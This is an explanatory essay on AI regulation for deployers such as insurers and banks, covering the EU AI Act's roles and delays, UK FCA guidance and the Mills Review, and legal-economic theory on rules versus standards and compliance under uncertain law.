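# Why AI deployers ask for more specific rules, and what happens when they get them

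## Who are AI deployers, and what makes a rule specific or vague?

An AI deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a bank that screens loan applications with AI or a hospital that uses it to summarise patient records. Most deployers buy access to another company's model rather than train their own, but they remain legally responsible for much of what it does to their customers, patients or staff. Many complain that the rules on AI are too vague to act on, and they ask governments and AI companies for more specific ones. Firms made the same complaint about financial, medical and privacy law long before AI, and legal scholars have a fairly developed theory of when a law should be specific.

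### From the model to the claimant

A car insurer in the European Union might handle claims with a language model. A customer reports a dented door through a chat window. The system reads the report, the photographs and the policy, then recommends that the insurer pay in full, pay part or refuse. A model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the language model and sells access to it. A software company builds a claims product around the model by writing the instructions, connecting the insurer's records and designing the screen that staff see. The insurer, which buys and uses the product, is the deployer. The claimant is the affected person, who signed no contract with any AI company and may not know that one had a part in the decision.

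The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA, 2026) surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. They relied heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models that others had trained. Chatbots that give information on claims were already in production, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's account of the results. Only 84 of the 957 uses that insurers reported involved AI agents, which are more autonomous, and most of those were at an early stage.

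The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives these companies roles that overlap more than the example suggests. Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The software company in the example is therefore a provider too. The Act calls such a company a "downstream provider", according to the Austrian regulator RTR, no matter who made the underlying model. An insurer that builds its own claims tool on a bought-in model, without a software company, can be both provider and deployer. DLA Piper reports that insurers prefer to build this way for core processes where they want an edge over competitors.

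The European Commission's original proposal for the Act used the term "user" instead of "deployer". Yesiltuna (2026) describes how some proposals in the European Parliament's committees replaced it. Others would have added a definition of "affected person", since the person a system affects is often not the one operating it.

### Four layers of rules

The car insurer has to look in four places to learn what it may do with its claims tool. Statutes are the most general, and EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) lists the relevant ones. The Insurance Distribution Directive, which predates the widespread use of AI in insurance, requires insurers to act "honestly, fairly and professionally" in their customers' best interests. The AI Act adds much heavier duties for "high-risk" uses. These duties will apply from December 2027, after a delay. In insurance, the high-risk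 list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so the Act adds little for a car insurer's claims tool beyond transparency, such as telling customers they are dealing with an AI system.

EIOPA's Opinion is guidance, meaning a regulator's published, non-binding reading of the law. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and added no new requirements. It expects insurers to assess how much harm each AI system could do and to take measures in proportion. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy from others. If the supplier's intellectual property rights keep the insurer from examining the model, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits or the insurer's own testing. This is principles-based regulation, which states broad duties or outcomes and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. Prescriptive rules or guidance also state the steps to take,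 an approach EIOPA deliberately avoided. In an annex, it lists records an insurer might keep and ways to measure fairness, but warns that these examples should not be read as prescriptive. EIOPA does not settle whether a person must look at each claim refusal before it goes out, which is probably the first thing a claims manager would ask.

Technical standards are documents in which expert bodies describe how to build, test or manage a product. The Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them for the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. By October 2026 one had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its publisher keeps up to date. That standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it is more useful to the insurer's suppliers than to the insurer.

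The claims manager does get an answer from the usage policy, the contract terms that set out what customers may do with an AI company's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "determining the outcome of a claim" as a high-risk use. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before the insurer acts on it, and the insurer must tell the claimant that it used AI. Where the law allows, Anthropic waives the review if the insurer pays the claim in full, but not if it reduces the payment. A shorter provision in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. It largely leaves customers to judge which steps in handling a claim are high-stakes.

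So the car insurer's most exact instruction about claims comes from a contract with a private company, for a use that the AI Act doesn't classify as high-risk. The insurer may lose access to the model if it breaks the contract, whereas it answers to a supervisor if it breaks the statute.

### Rules and standards

The difference between Anthropic's clause and the directive's is the one lawyers have long drawn between rules and standards. A rule is a legal requirement whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h. A standard, in this legal sense rather than the technical one, is a requirement whose content a judge or official works out case by case afterwards, such as "drive with reasonable care". Drivers can check their speed on the speedometer, but they have to guess what a judge will later consider reasonable given the rain, the hour and the children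 on the pavement.

The Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses the choice largely in terms of who must work out what the law should require, and when. To write a rule, the lawmaker must learn in advance which conduct is harmful, so rules usually cost more to create. A standard costs less to write, but the people subject to it, and the judges or officials who enforce it, must work out what it requires each time they apply it.

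If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper after more than *F*/*s* uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule on refused claims costs a regulator an extra €1 million in study and consultation, and saves insurers €10,000 in legal advice each time one of them sets up a claims process. The savings cover the extra cost after 100 such uses, and EIOPA's survey alone reached 347 insurers.

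Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, used waste chemicals to illustrate why specific rules are more worthwhile for common activities. Many small dry cleaners have to dispose of the same fluids, so it makes sense for the lawmaker to study the question once and list the permitted methods. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the list may be wasted effort, because the case may never arise. The frequency that matters is how often people do the activity, which can be very often even where few cases reach a court.

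Kaplow also expects people's conduct to match the law more closely when they can learn cheaply what it requires. Fewer people will do something harmful in the mistaken hope that the law does not cover it, and fewer will give up something harmless out of fear that it does. Giving up lawful and useful activity because of legal risk or cost is called a chilling effect. An example would be an insurer that leaves a good claims tool switched off because its lawyers cannot say what "fairly" requires of it.

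Claims handling resembles dry cleaning in that many firms face the same question repeatedly. AI changes quickly, though, so a rule written this year may fit badly next year. Kaplow replies that lawmakers can revise rules, as they often do in tax and environmental law, and that the prospect of revision reduces a rule's benefit without eliminating it. Under a standard, the law can change without notice, and people have to predict the change themselves. This is a fair reply if revisions keep up with AI, but they may not.

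Another well-known drawback of rules is that lawmakers write them in advance around typical cases, so they cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Under a 50 km/h limit, a careful driver who does 60 on an empty road at dawn breaks the law, while one who does 50 through fog past a school does not. A rule that a person must review every refused claim would delay the refusal of a claim that a customer had sent twice by mistake, but it wouldn't help a customer whom the chatbot talked out of claiming at all. Firms may also do what a rule literally requires without serving its purpose, which is known as box-ticking. For example, a reviewer could meet the review requirement by approving four hundred refusals an hour. In fields such as tax, Kaplow adds, exact rules can make evasion easier because people can see where the limit is.

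Comparing real rules with perfectly applied standards overstates this drawback. A standard fits every case perfectly only if the judge has unlimited time to weigh everything, and nobody commissions expert studies for a small dispute. Kaplow points out that tax codes draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked to set the right tax bill. How many distinctions a law makes is a separate matter from whether the lawmaker settles them before or after the event. "A person must review every refusal" and a ten-page schedule of who must review which refusals are both rules, because both are set in advance.

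Laws don't divide neatly into rules and standards. Kaplow treats a law as more rule-like the more people can know in advance about how officials will apply it, whatever its wording. A court precedent therefore turns part of a standard into a rule, and a regulator's public statement does so to a lesser degree. Guidance is useful to a firm mostly because it makes the law's application more predictable. Each interpretation EIOPA publishes makes the meaning of "fairly" a little less open, although an insurer cannot rely on an interpretation as it could on a statute.

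### What "more specific" can mean

A deployer that asks for a more specific rule may want any of four things: more precise wording, clearer limits on who is covered, an approved method, or protection for those who follow it. For each, the table gives a vague and a specific version of the car insurer's duty. These versions are illustrations, not quotations from any law.

| What becomes specific | Vague version | Specific version |
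|---|---|---|
| Wording | The insurer shall ensure appropriate human oversight of claims decisions. | Before the insurer refuses or reduces a claim, a trained claims handler with power to change the outcome shall review the file. |
| Boundary | These duties apply to AI systems with a significant effect on customers. | These duties apply to AI systems that recommend whether to pay a claim or how much. They do not apply to systems that only sort or summarise documents. |
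| Approved method | The insurer shall test its system for unfair bias. | An insurer may meet the duty to test for bias by having staff decide 1,000 random claims afresh every quarter and comparing the system's error rates for men and women. |
| Protection | The supervisor will take the insurer's efforts into account. | The supervisor shall not fine an insurer for a biased outcome if the insurer ran the approved test, kept the results and corrected the faults it found. |

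With precise wording, a firm knows what it has to do. Precision is always a matter of degree. Anthropic's clause is much more exact than the directive's, but it requires the reviewer to review "meaningfully" without specifying how many minutes that takes.

A boundary determines whether a firm has to do anything at all. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). According to the law firm William Fry, the draft places AI that insurers use solely for claims management outside the high-risk category. A life insurer's pricing system, by contrast, stays high-risk even if it can also help detect fraud. A firm whose systems fall outside the category does not need details about the high-risk duties.

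An approved method is one way of meeting a duty that the regulator accepts in advance, without ruling out others. EIOPA's annex gives insurers no such method for fairness. It describes five measures and leaves the choice to the insurer. Under one, "demographic parity", each group gets the favourable outcome at the same rate. Under another, "equalized odds", the system is equally accurate for each group. An insurer often cannot satisfy both. Suppose a system approves 90% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones, whoever makes them. If 90% of one group's claims are valid and 70% of another's, it will approve 82% of the first group's claims and 66% of the second's, which satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. EIOPA warns that some of the measures may also conflict with the insurance principle that customers who bear the same risk pay the same price.

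Protection means what lawyers call a safe harbor, a provision that shields a firm from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Under the AI Act's partial safe harbor, a high-risk system that conforms to technical standards formally recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Firms can also be given a method for complying without this protection. The Commission presents the Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models as a practical way to comply, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only the recognised standards bring the presumption.

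A rule can be precise without assuring deployers that following it will satisfy their regulator. Anthropic tells customers that its requirements do not replace local law. A car insurer that has a qualified person review every refused claim has kept its side of the contract with Anthropic, but it still has no assurance from its regulator that it treated the claimant fairly.

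## What have AI deployers asked for, and what have they received?

In 2025 and 2026, deployers in the UK and the EU complained of unclear rules, though they worked under very different laws. British financial regulators had written no rules specific to AI and did not want any. The EU had passed the AI Act, which has more than a hundred articles, but had not yet explained some of its most important terms. In response, the main British regulator published examples of good and poor practice, while the EU issued draft guidelines and delayed some of the Act's requirements.

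### Old rules for new systems

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, has long declined to write rules for AI. Its existing rules apply to a lending decision whether a clerk or a model makes it. Two of them matter most to deployers. The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally answerable for parts of the business, and the FCA can penalise an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

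Both are standards in the legal sense. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model that turns out to reject too many self-employed applicants. The FCA will judge afterwards whether the head of lending took reasonable steps. Reading the supplier's test results might be enough, or the FCA might expect separate tests on the bank's own customers. The head of lending has to guess which, with a personal fine at stake.

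LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reprints an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes firms that welcomed the FCA's refusal to regulate AI separately but struggled to apply the existing framework to new and untested situations. Participants in the AI Sprint, an event the FCA held in 2025, also wanted the regulator to explain how its rules apply to AI, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. The official material was also scattered. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced something relevant to AI in finance within 18 months, each with a different mandate and different legal tools.

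### What MPs asked for

In January 2026, MPs made the complaint a formal demand. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) drew on 84 written submissions and concluded that the regulators' approach gave firms "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI. The committee, a cross-party group that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, had heard that senior managers were unsure what the rules would require of them personally if an AI system harmed customers, and that firms were adopting AI more slowly as a result.

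The claim about slow adoption is the weaker of the two. Firms and trade bodies with a grievance are more likely than others to write to a parliamentary committee, and a firm that blames the regulator for a product it never launched cannot easily show that clearer rules would have changed its decision. The uncertainty over personal accountability is easier to believe, because it comes from the wording of the regime.

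The committee did more than pass on what firms had told it. The law firm HFW's *AI in financial services* lists its concerns as opaque decisions in credit and insurance, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, misleading financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT, and fraud. HFW's lawyers read the evidence as showing that regulators reacted to events and left firms to work out the law for themselves. On this view, vague rules failed customers as well as firms, because nobody could say in advance what protection an AI-driven lender's customers were due.

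The committee asked the FCA to publish "comprehensive, practical guidance" by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what the regulator expects of senior managers. It also wanted regulators to include AI scenarios in their stress tests, according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*.

The FCA was already offering firms help with AI. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the committee that 132 firms had applied in 2025 to use its "supercharged sandbox", where they can experiment with AI, and around 50 had applied for AI Live Testing, in which firms test AI systems with the regulator's support. The Stack reports both figures as signs of high demand, but they are ambiguous evidence of demand for clarity because the sandbox also offers firms Nvidia's technology.

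The Treasury Committee published the regulators' replies as *AI in financial services* (2026) on 16 April 2026. The FCA accepted that firms needed more help and promised more guidance through examples of good and poor practice rather than new rules. Eight days later it released findings from its work with around 140 firms during 2025. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), one finding was that firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks. The FCA added no new expectations on this point, though many deployers had hoped it would solve the problem.

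### Some want examples, others fear them

While the regulators were preparing their replies, the FCA was also running the Mills Review, an inquiry led by the FCA executive Sheldon Mills into the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. TheCityUK, a lobby group for financial and professional services, sent in a submission that the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote from interviews with members and their written comments. The members included large retail banks, insurers, investment platforms and wealth managers. TheCityUK's *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* is useful because it records a disagreement that lobby groups usually play down.

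The members described were all broadly content with the existing framework. Some wanted the FCA to publish illustrative, non-binding scenarios showing how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply to particular uses of AI. Others warned that such examples could "harden into de facto prescriptive rules" and wanted the FCA to publish only in response to a clearly defined problem, with evidence that it exists.

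The members who wanted examples asked how liability divides among the companies behind an AI service, who must be able to audit what, and which protections the customer keeps. According to TheCityUK, the Consumer Duty was designed mainly for a direct relationship between one firm and its customer. An AI service often involves a longer chain, with a bank at one end and technology companies that the FCA does not regulate at the other. These members also told TheCityUK that firms may know much less about a system than its supplier does and have little bargaining power over the largest providers. A bank therefore cannot always obtain the documents that a cautious supervisor might want to see.

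TheCityUK's more cautious members feared that overly specific examples would turn into checklists. Suppose the FCA publishes an example in which a bank has staff read 5% of its chatbot's conversations every week. A second bank has staff read 2% but runs automatic checks on every conversation, which may well protect customers better. Its compliance officer has to justify the difference to supervisors, and raising the figure to 5% is easier. After a few years most banks read 5%, even though the FCA has never made a rule about it.

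The submission proposed two regulators as models for a middle course. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, publishes scenario-based guidance that TheCityUK considered concrete without being too prescriptive. Singapore's financial regulator regularly updates its policy notes so that its expectations can change with the technology. TheCityUK cited the EU's rules on labelling AI-generated content as a warning that detailed requirements can be hard to put into practice.

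Besides clarity, TheCityUK asked supervisors to tolerate some errors from AI systems, and to avoid burdening regulated firms with so many risk warnings and pop-ups that customers leave for general-purpose chatbots. It also wanted "same service, same regulation", meaning comparable requirements for unregulated companies whose chatbots give something close to financial advice. Its members would gain from all these changes whether or not the present rules are clear, so the submission is better evidence of what the industry wants than of how badly unclear rules have hurt it.

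### The Mills Review and the October examples

The FCA published the Mills Review in early July 2026, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) discussed it alongside the MPs' criticism of regulators. The review called the UK's principles-based framework a "credible foundation" for a financial system that uses AI, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Its seven recommendations left the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, though the firm's lawyers expected the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI. The FCA would also look again at the "regulatory perimeter" within three to six months. This is the line between activities that need its authorisation and those that do not, and TheCityUK's members had complained about it.

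Sanders (2026) reported in *'An essential guiding light for firms'* that industry figures broadly welcomed the recommendations, although some warned that regulators and firms had to stay aligned. Andrew Goodwin, chief executive of the advice firm Truly Independent, was less enthusiastic, and in *As the regulator plays catch-up, should advisers race towards AI's cutting edge?* (2026) he took the review as evidence that the FCA was "playing catch-up". In TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a lawyer at the firm pointed to a difficulty that no review could remove. She argued that as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them, the question "who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer and more important to get right.

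The promised examples followed on 19 October 2026, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) sorts observations from the regulator's supervision, talks with industry and testing schemes into good practice and "areas for improvement". According to LawFuel, it covers three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails. One theme was the risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*).

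A compliance officer can now use the publication to compare the firm's arrangements with conduct the regulator has approved or criticised, in the areas the committee had found least clear. The publication also confirms that no separate AI rulebook is coming, so firms can stop waiting for one. But the examples don't change the underlying duties, and copying a good one doesn't give a firm a safe harbour. The head of lending in the earlier example must still take reasonable steps, and is personally accountable if the FCA later decides those steps fell short.

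Lawyers disagreed about how much this helped. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued a month later that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (Rundle, 2026) located the problem with senior managers, as the committee had. Latham & Watkins was more practical, advising firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices, have evidence ready of how they meet the FCA's expectations, and expect closer supervision.

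That is sensible advice, but it is also how examples come to be treated as rules, as TheCityUK's cautious members feared. If law firms told clients to measure themselves against the examples and supervisors asked for the results, this would happen even without the FCA calling the examples binding. The prospect of enforcement adds to the pressure. Firms had asked for help in understanding their duties, but several of their advisers took the FCA's publication as a warning. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* relays lawyers' warnings that the regulator might act on failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone also treated the publication mainly as a reminder to put controls in place.

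The FCA has kept adding to its examples. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that, on the day the FCA published them, it also urged AI providers to make the limits of chatbots' financial guidance clearer and had begun to fold six of the review's recommendations into existing work. Five weeks later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on systems that carry out tasks for customers rather than only answering them. It sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, which partly meets TheCityUK's request for clearer expectations of AI companies. O’Hanlon's *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (2026) reports that firms must communicate transparently with consumers, a requirement that will probably need examples of its own.

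### How many firms blame unclear rules

Submissions and lawyers' comments show that the complaint exists, but not how common it is. Regulators' surveys give a better indication. The Bank of England and the FCA have run four, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), the latest survey found that 86% of firms had adopted AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey.

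Adoption therefore rose by eleven percentage points while firms were complaining of unclear rules. The regulators published the result only a week after the FCA's examples, so the examples cannot have caused the rise. This is evidence against any strong version of the claim that vague rules kept AI out of British finance. It is weaker evidence about particular uses, because a bank that summarises meetings with AI counts as an adopter even if its lawyers have blocked an AI system that would decide on loans. Jakubowski reports that firms still made limited use of AI for autonomous trading, but the risk of losing money very quickly could explain that caution without any legal uncertainty.

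The 2024 survey, which 118 firms answered, is more useful on the reasons. For each body of law, the regulators asked firms whether it constrained their use of AI, and whether the problem was its burden or a lack of clarity. About a third of firms complained of the burden of data protection law. Fewer complained about a lack of clarity. They did so most often over intellectual property, where a little under a fifth of firms mentioned it, and less often over the Consumer Duty.

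These answers may be biased because the firms were replying to the bodies that regulate them. Firms may hope that complaints will bring lighter rules, which would push the figures up. They may also hesitate to tell their supervisor that they don't understand their obligations, which would push down the figure for unclear rules in particular. Still, the survey invited every respondent to name unclear rules as a problem, and most did not.

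### The EU's missed deadlines

The AI Act's legislators expected firms to need help working out whether their systems were high-risk, so they required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. This would have given firms six months to prepare. The Commission missed the deadline and published its draft on 19 May, less than eleven weeks before the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

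The technical standards were later still. The table shows the main dates in the original plan and what became of them.

| Item | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 |
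| Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The delay to the technical standards also hurts deployers. The Act requires a bank that uses a high-risk credit-scoring system to follow the provider's instructions for use. The provider has to write those instructions, build in a way for people to oversee the system and state how accurate it is. It would normally take the details from the technical standards, and following recognised standards also gives it a legal advantage. Without them, each provider has to guess what the Act requires, and a bank with three providers may receive instructions based on three different guesses.

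### How the draft guidelines classify a system

A system can be high-risk under the Act either because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, or because its purpose is on the Act's own list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and some decisions about public benefits. The list is the relevant part for most banks, insurers and employers.

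One case in the draft is the life insurer's pricing system. It sets premiums from an applicant's age, medical history and habits, so it clearly has a listed purpose under the classification.

The Act then excludes some listed systems from the category because they have little influence on the decision. A system may qualify for this exclusion if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares for an assessment. Software that sorts incoming applications into folders would qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, however small its part in the decision. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone's health, finances, behaviour or similar characteristics, which the pricing system does.

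The system's ability to detect fraud does not help the insurer either. The Act explicitly excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, but a system with a listed purpose is still covered if it also has a harmless one.

The draft is therefore clear about pricing in life insurance and about the car insurer's claims tool. Cases between the two are harder. A life insurer might use a language model to summarise medical records for the person who sets the premium. A summary that only shortens the records looks like preparation, but one that also notes an elevated risk of heart disease looks like an evaluation of the applicant's health, and so like profiling. The same tool could write both kinds. The insurer can learn from published examples which features matter, but someone at the firm still has to look at what the tool writes, and even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

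### More time instead of an answer

In July 2025, the heads of more than forty large European companies, including Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, instead asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act's main duties for two years. In an open letter, they complained of unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex regulation. A Commission spokesman said within days that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems.

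The Commission's proposal tied the delay to the missing documents. The duties for listed uses would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027. The duties for products would begin twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred certainty and made those two deadlines the fixed start dates. The amending regulation of 2026 gives firms dates they can plan around, but the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready.

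Critics of the delay say it did not reduce the uncertainty. They are largely right about the law's content, because postponing a duty does not make it clearer. A bank that signs a five-year contract for a scoring system in 2026 will still be using it when the duties begin, so it needs to know now how the law will treat it. The delay did give firms that misclassify their systems this year time to correct the mistake before the duties apply, and it gave the Commission time to finish the guidelines.

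Some lawmakers suspect that calls for clarity serve mainly to postpone the law. The open letter gives them some support. Its signatories wanted the two years for "further simplification" of the rules as well as for preparation, and simplification means lighter duties, which clearer guidelines would not provide. Delay also benefits companies regardless of clarity, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Each extra month lets more systems qualify for the exemption.

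The suspicion does not explain the missed deadlines, which were the fault of the Commission and the standards bodies, not the firms. Firms that needed clarity and firms that wanted a postponement asked for the same thing while the documents were missing, so no one can yet tell them apart. That will be easier once the final guidelines and technical standards are out, because a firm that only needed to know what the Act requires will have no reason to ask for another delay.

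## Why do firms want specific rules?

Firms that ask for specific rules usually say they want to know what the law requires. This is a good reason, and economists have a fairly exact account of the costs of legal uncertainty. Firms less often mention the other advantages of a specific rule, which can shift blame, settle an internal argument, constrain competitors or take a long time to write.

### The cost of a threshold nobody can see

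A vague law can lead one firm to do too much to comply and another too little, as Calfee and Craswell showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They also developed the argument in two journal articles, *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In one of their examples, a railway's engines throw sparks into farmers' fields. The railway can run fewer trains or buy better spark arresters, and after a fire a court will decide whether it was careful enough.

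If the railway cannot tell how much care the court will require, it has two conflicting incentives. It might get away with carelessness, which gives it less reason to be careful. But each extra precaution makes the court more likely to find the railway not at fault, and then the railway pays nothing, even for fires that a careful railway would have caused. Which incentive is stronger depends on how uncertain the law is and how the penalty works.

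A British car insurer that assesses claims with AI might face the same problem. Suppose the law requires "adequate" human review, and the insurer spends *x* thousand pounds a year on reviewers. If the regulator later decides that adequate review would have cost more than *x*, the insurer pays a penalty of 100, meaning £100,000. The insurer's lawyers cannot see this threshold. Their best guess is 50, and they think the true figure follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around 50 with standard deviation *s*, so there is about a two-thirds chance that it lies within *s* of 50. The insurer chooses *x* to minimise its expected cost:

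*x* + 100(1 − Φ((*x* − 50)/*s*))

The first term is what the insurer spends. The fraction (*x* − 50)/*s* is the number of standard deviations by which that spending exceeds the best guess. Φ converts this number into the probability that the threshold is below *x*, meaning that the insurer has done enough. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives the probability of falling short, and multiplying the result by 100 gives the expected penalty.

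If the lawyers know that the threshold is exactly 50, the insurer spends £50,000, because spending less would cost it £100,000 and spending more would gain it nothing.

If *s* is 5, an insurer that spends £50,000 has an even chance of paying the penalty. Another £1,000 of review would cut the expected penalty by about £8,000, so the insurer spends more. Each further £1,000 saves less, because fewer of the possible thresholds are above what the insurer has already spent. At about £60,000, the next £1,000 saves only £1,000, and the insurer stops. If *s* is 20, the possible thresholds extend much higher, so the insurer stops at about £73,500.

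If *s* is 50, the possible thresholds are so spread out that another £1,000 of review never cuts the expected penalty by more than about £800, so no amount of review pays for itself. The insurer spends nothing and hopes that the regulator will require no review, which has a probability of 16%.

| Uncertainty (*s*) | Spending on review | Chance of a penalty | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
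| None | £50,000 | 0% | £50,000 |
| 5 | £60,200 | 2% | £62,300 |
| 20 | £73,500 | 12% | £85,500 |
| 50 | £0 | 84% | £84,100 |

The change from too much review to none is sudden. Spending is still above £72,000 when *s* is 30, but it falls to zero as soon as *s* is slightly higher. A regulator that sees an industry taking great care under a vague law therefore cannot assume that a somewhat vaguer law would change that care only slightly.

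### Paying for clarity

The expected costs in the table explain why a firm might welcome even a strict rule. When *s* is 20, the vague duty costs the insurer £85,500 on average, so it would be better off under a clear rule that required £85,000 of review. That is 70% more than its lawyers' best guess of what the vague duty requires.

Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* cites a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which three-quarters of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. The question was hypothetical, though, so saying yes committed them to nothing. Governments were also renegotiating international tax rules at the time, which gave businesses unusual reason to worry.

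In the table, the insurer's expected cost is slightly lower when *s* is 50 than when it is 20, so a firm bold enough to ignore a vague law may not mind if it becomes vaguer. This result depends on the fixed penalty. Baker and Raskolnikov argue that regulators tend to pursue the worst violations, and that some penalties grow with the size of the violation. They prove that under either condition, more uncertainty about what the law requires always makes the firm worse off, because it gains nothing extra by clearing the threshold easily but faces a higher expected penalty if it falls far short.

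If the insurer's penalty were £2 for every £1 of shortfall instead of a flat £100,000, the insurer would spend exactly £50,000 however vague the law was, because at that point another £1 has an even chance of saving £2. But its expected cost would rise to £54,000 when *s* is 5, £66,000 when it is 20 and £90,000 when it is 50. Calfee and Craswell had already shown that a penalty which starts at zero and grows with the violation removes the incentive to do too much, and that a suitable multiplier corrects the remaining incentive to do too little. Lawmakers can therefore get the conduct they want by changing the penalty and leaving the wording vague, although the firm would still prefer clear wording.

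Clearer law may also help the people it protects. In simulations, Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* found that less legal uncertainty tended to lead to more compliance and larger private gains.

### What the model leaves out

In the example, the insurer knows *s*, which no real compliance officer does, and it is indifferent to risk, so it treats a 1% chance of losing £100,000 the same as a bill for £1,000. The regulator also catches every violation. If the regulator checked only one insurer in three, the expected penalty would be about £33,000, and the insurer would ignore even a perfectly clear rule that required it to spend £50,000. Firms that are rarely inspected may therefore gain little from clearer rules.

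The example also doesn't let the insurer stop using AI, which may be the most important omission for deployers. Suppose the claims tool saves £80,000 a year before the cost of review and penalties. With a known threshold of 50, the insurer keeps the tool and gains £30,000. When *s* is 20, keeping the tool would lose it £5,500 on average, so it switches the tool off. Claimants then get whatever the insurer did before, which may be better or worse, instead of more careful decisions from AI.

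The model also assumes that all review is equally useful and that the threshold is fixed. But a firm can spend money on records that look good to a supervisor and do little for customers. Supervisors may also judge what is adequate by what other firms do, in which case nervous firms gradually raise the threshold for everyone.

### Banks that report too much

It is hard to tell when firms do too much, because outsiders seldom know how much would have been enough. Money-laundering reporting is easier to judge than most activities. Banks send their reports to the authorities, so researchers can compare the number of reports with what the authorities achieve.

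American banks file two main kinds of report. A specific rule requires them to report any cash transaction over $10,000, and launderers avoid this by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. Since 1996, banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. The authorities left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers could not plan around it and banks would have to keep learning how laundering works.

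*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks behave under this second duty. A bank that monitors a transaction gets uncertain evidence about whether it is criminal, and can only choose whether to report it. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an honest customer.

If fines are very low, the bank does not monitor transactions. If fines are moderate, it monitors them and reports the ones that look suspicious. If fines are very high, it reports every transaction, which helps investigators no more than reporting none. As fines increase, prosecutions therefore rise at first and then fall.

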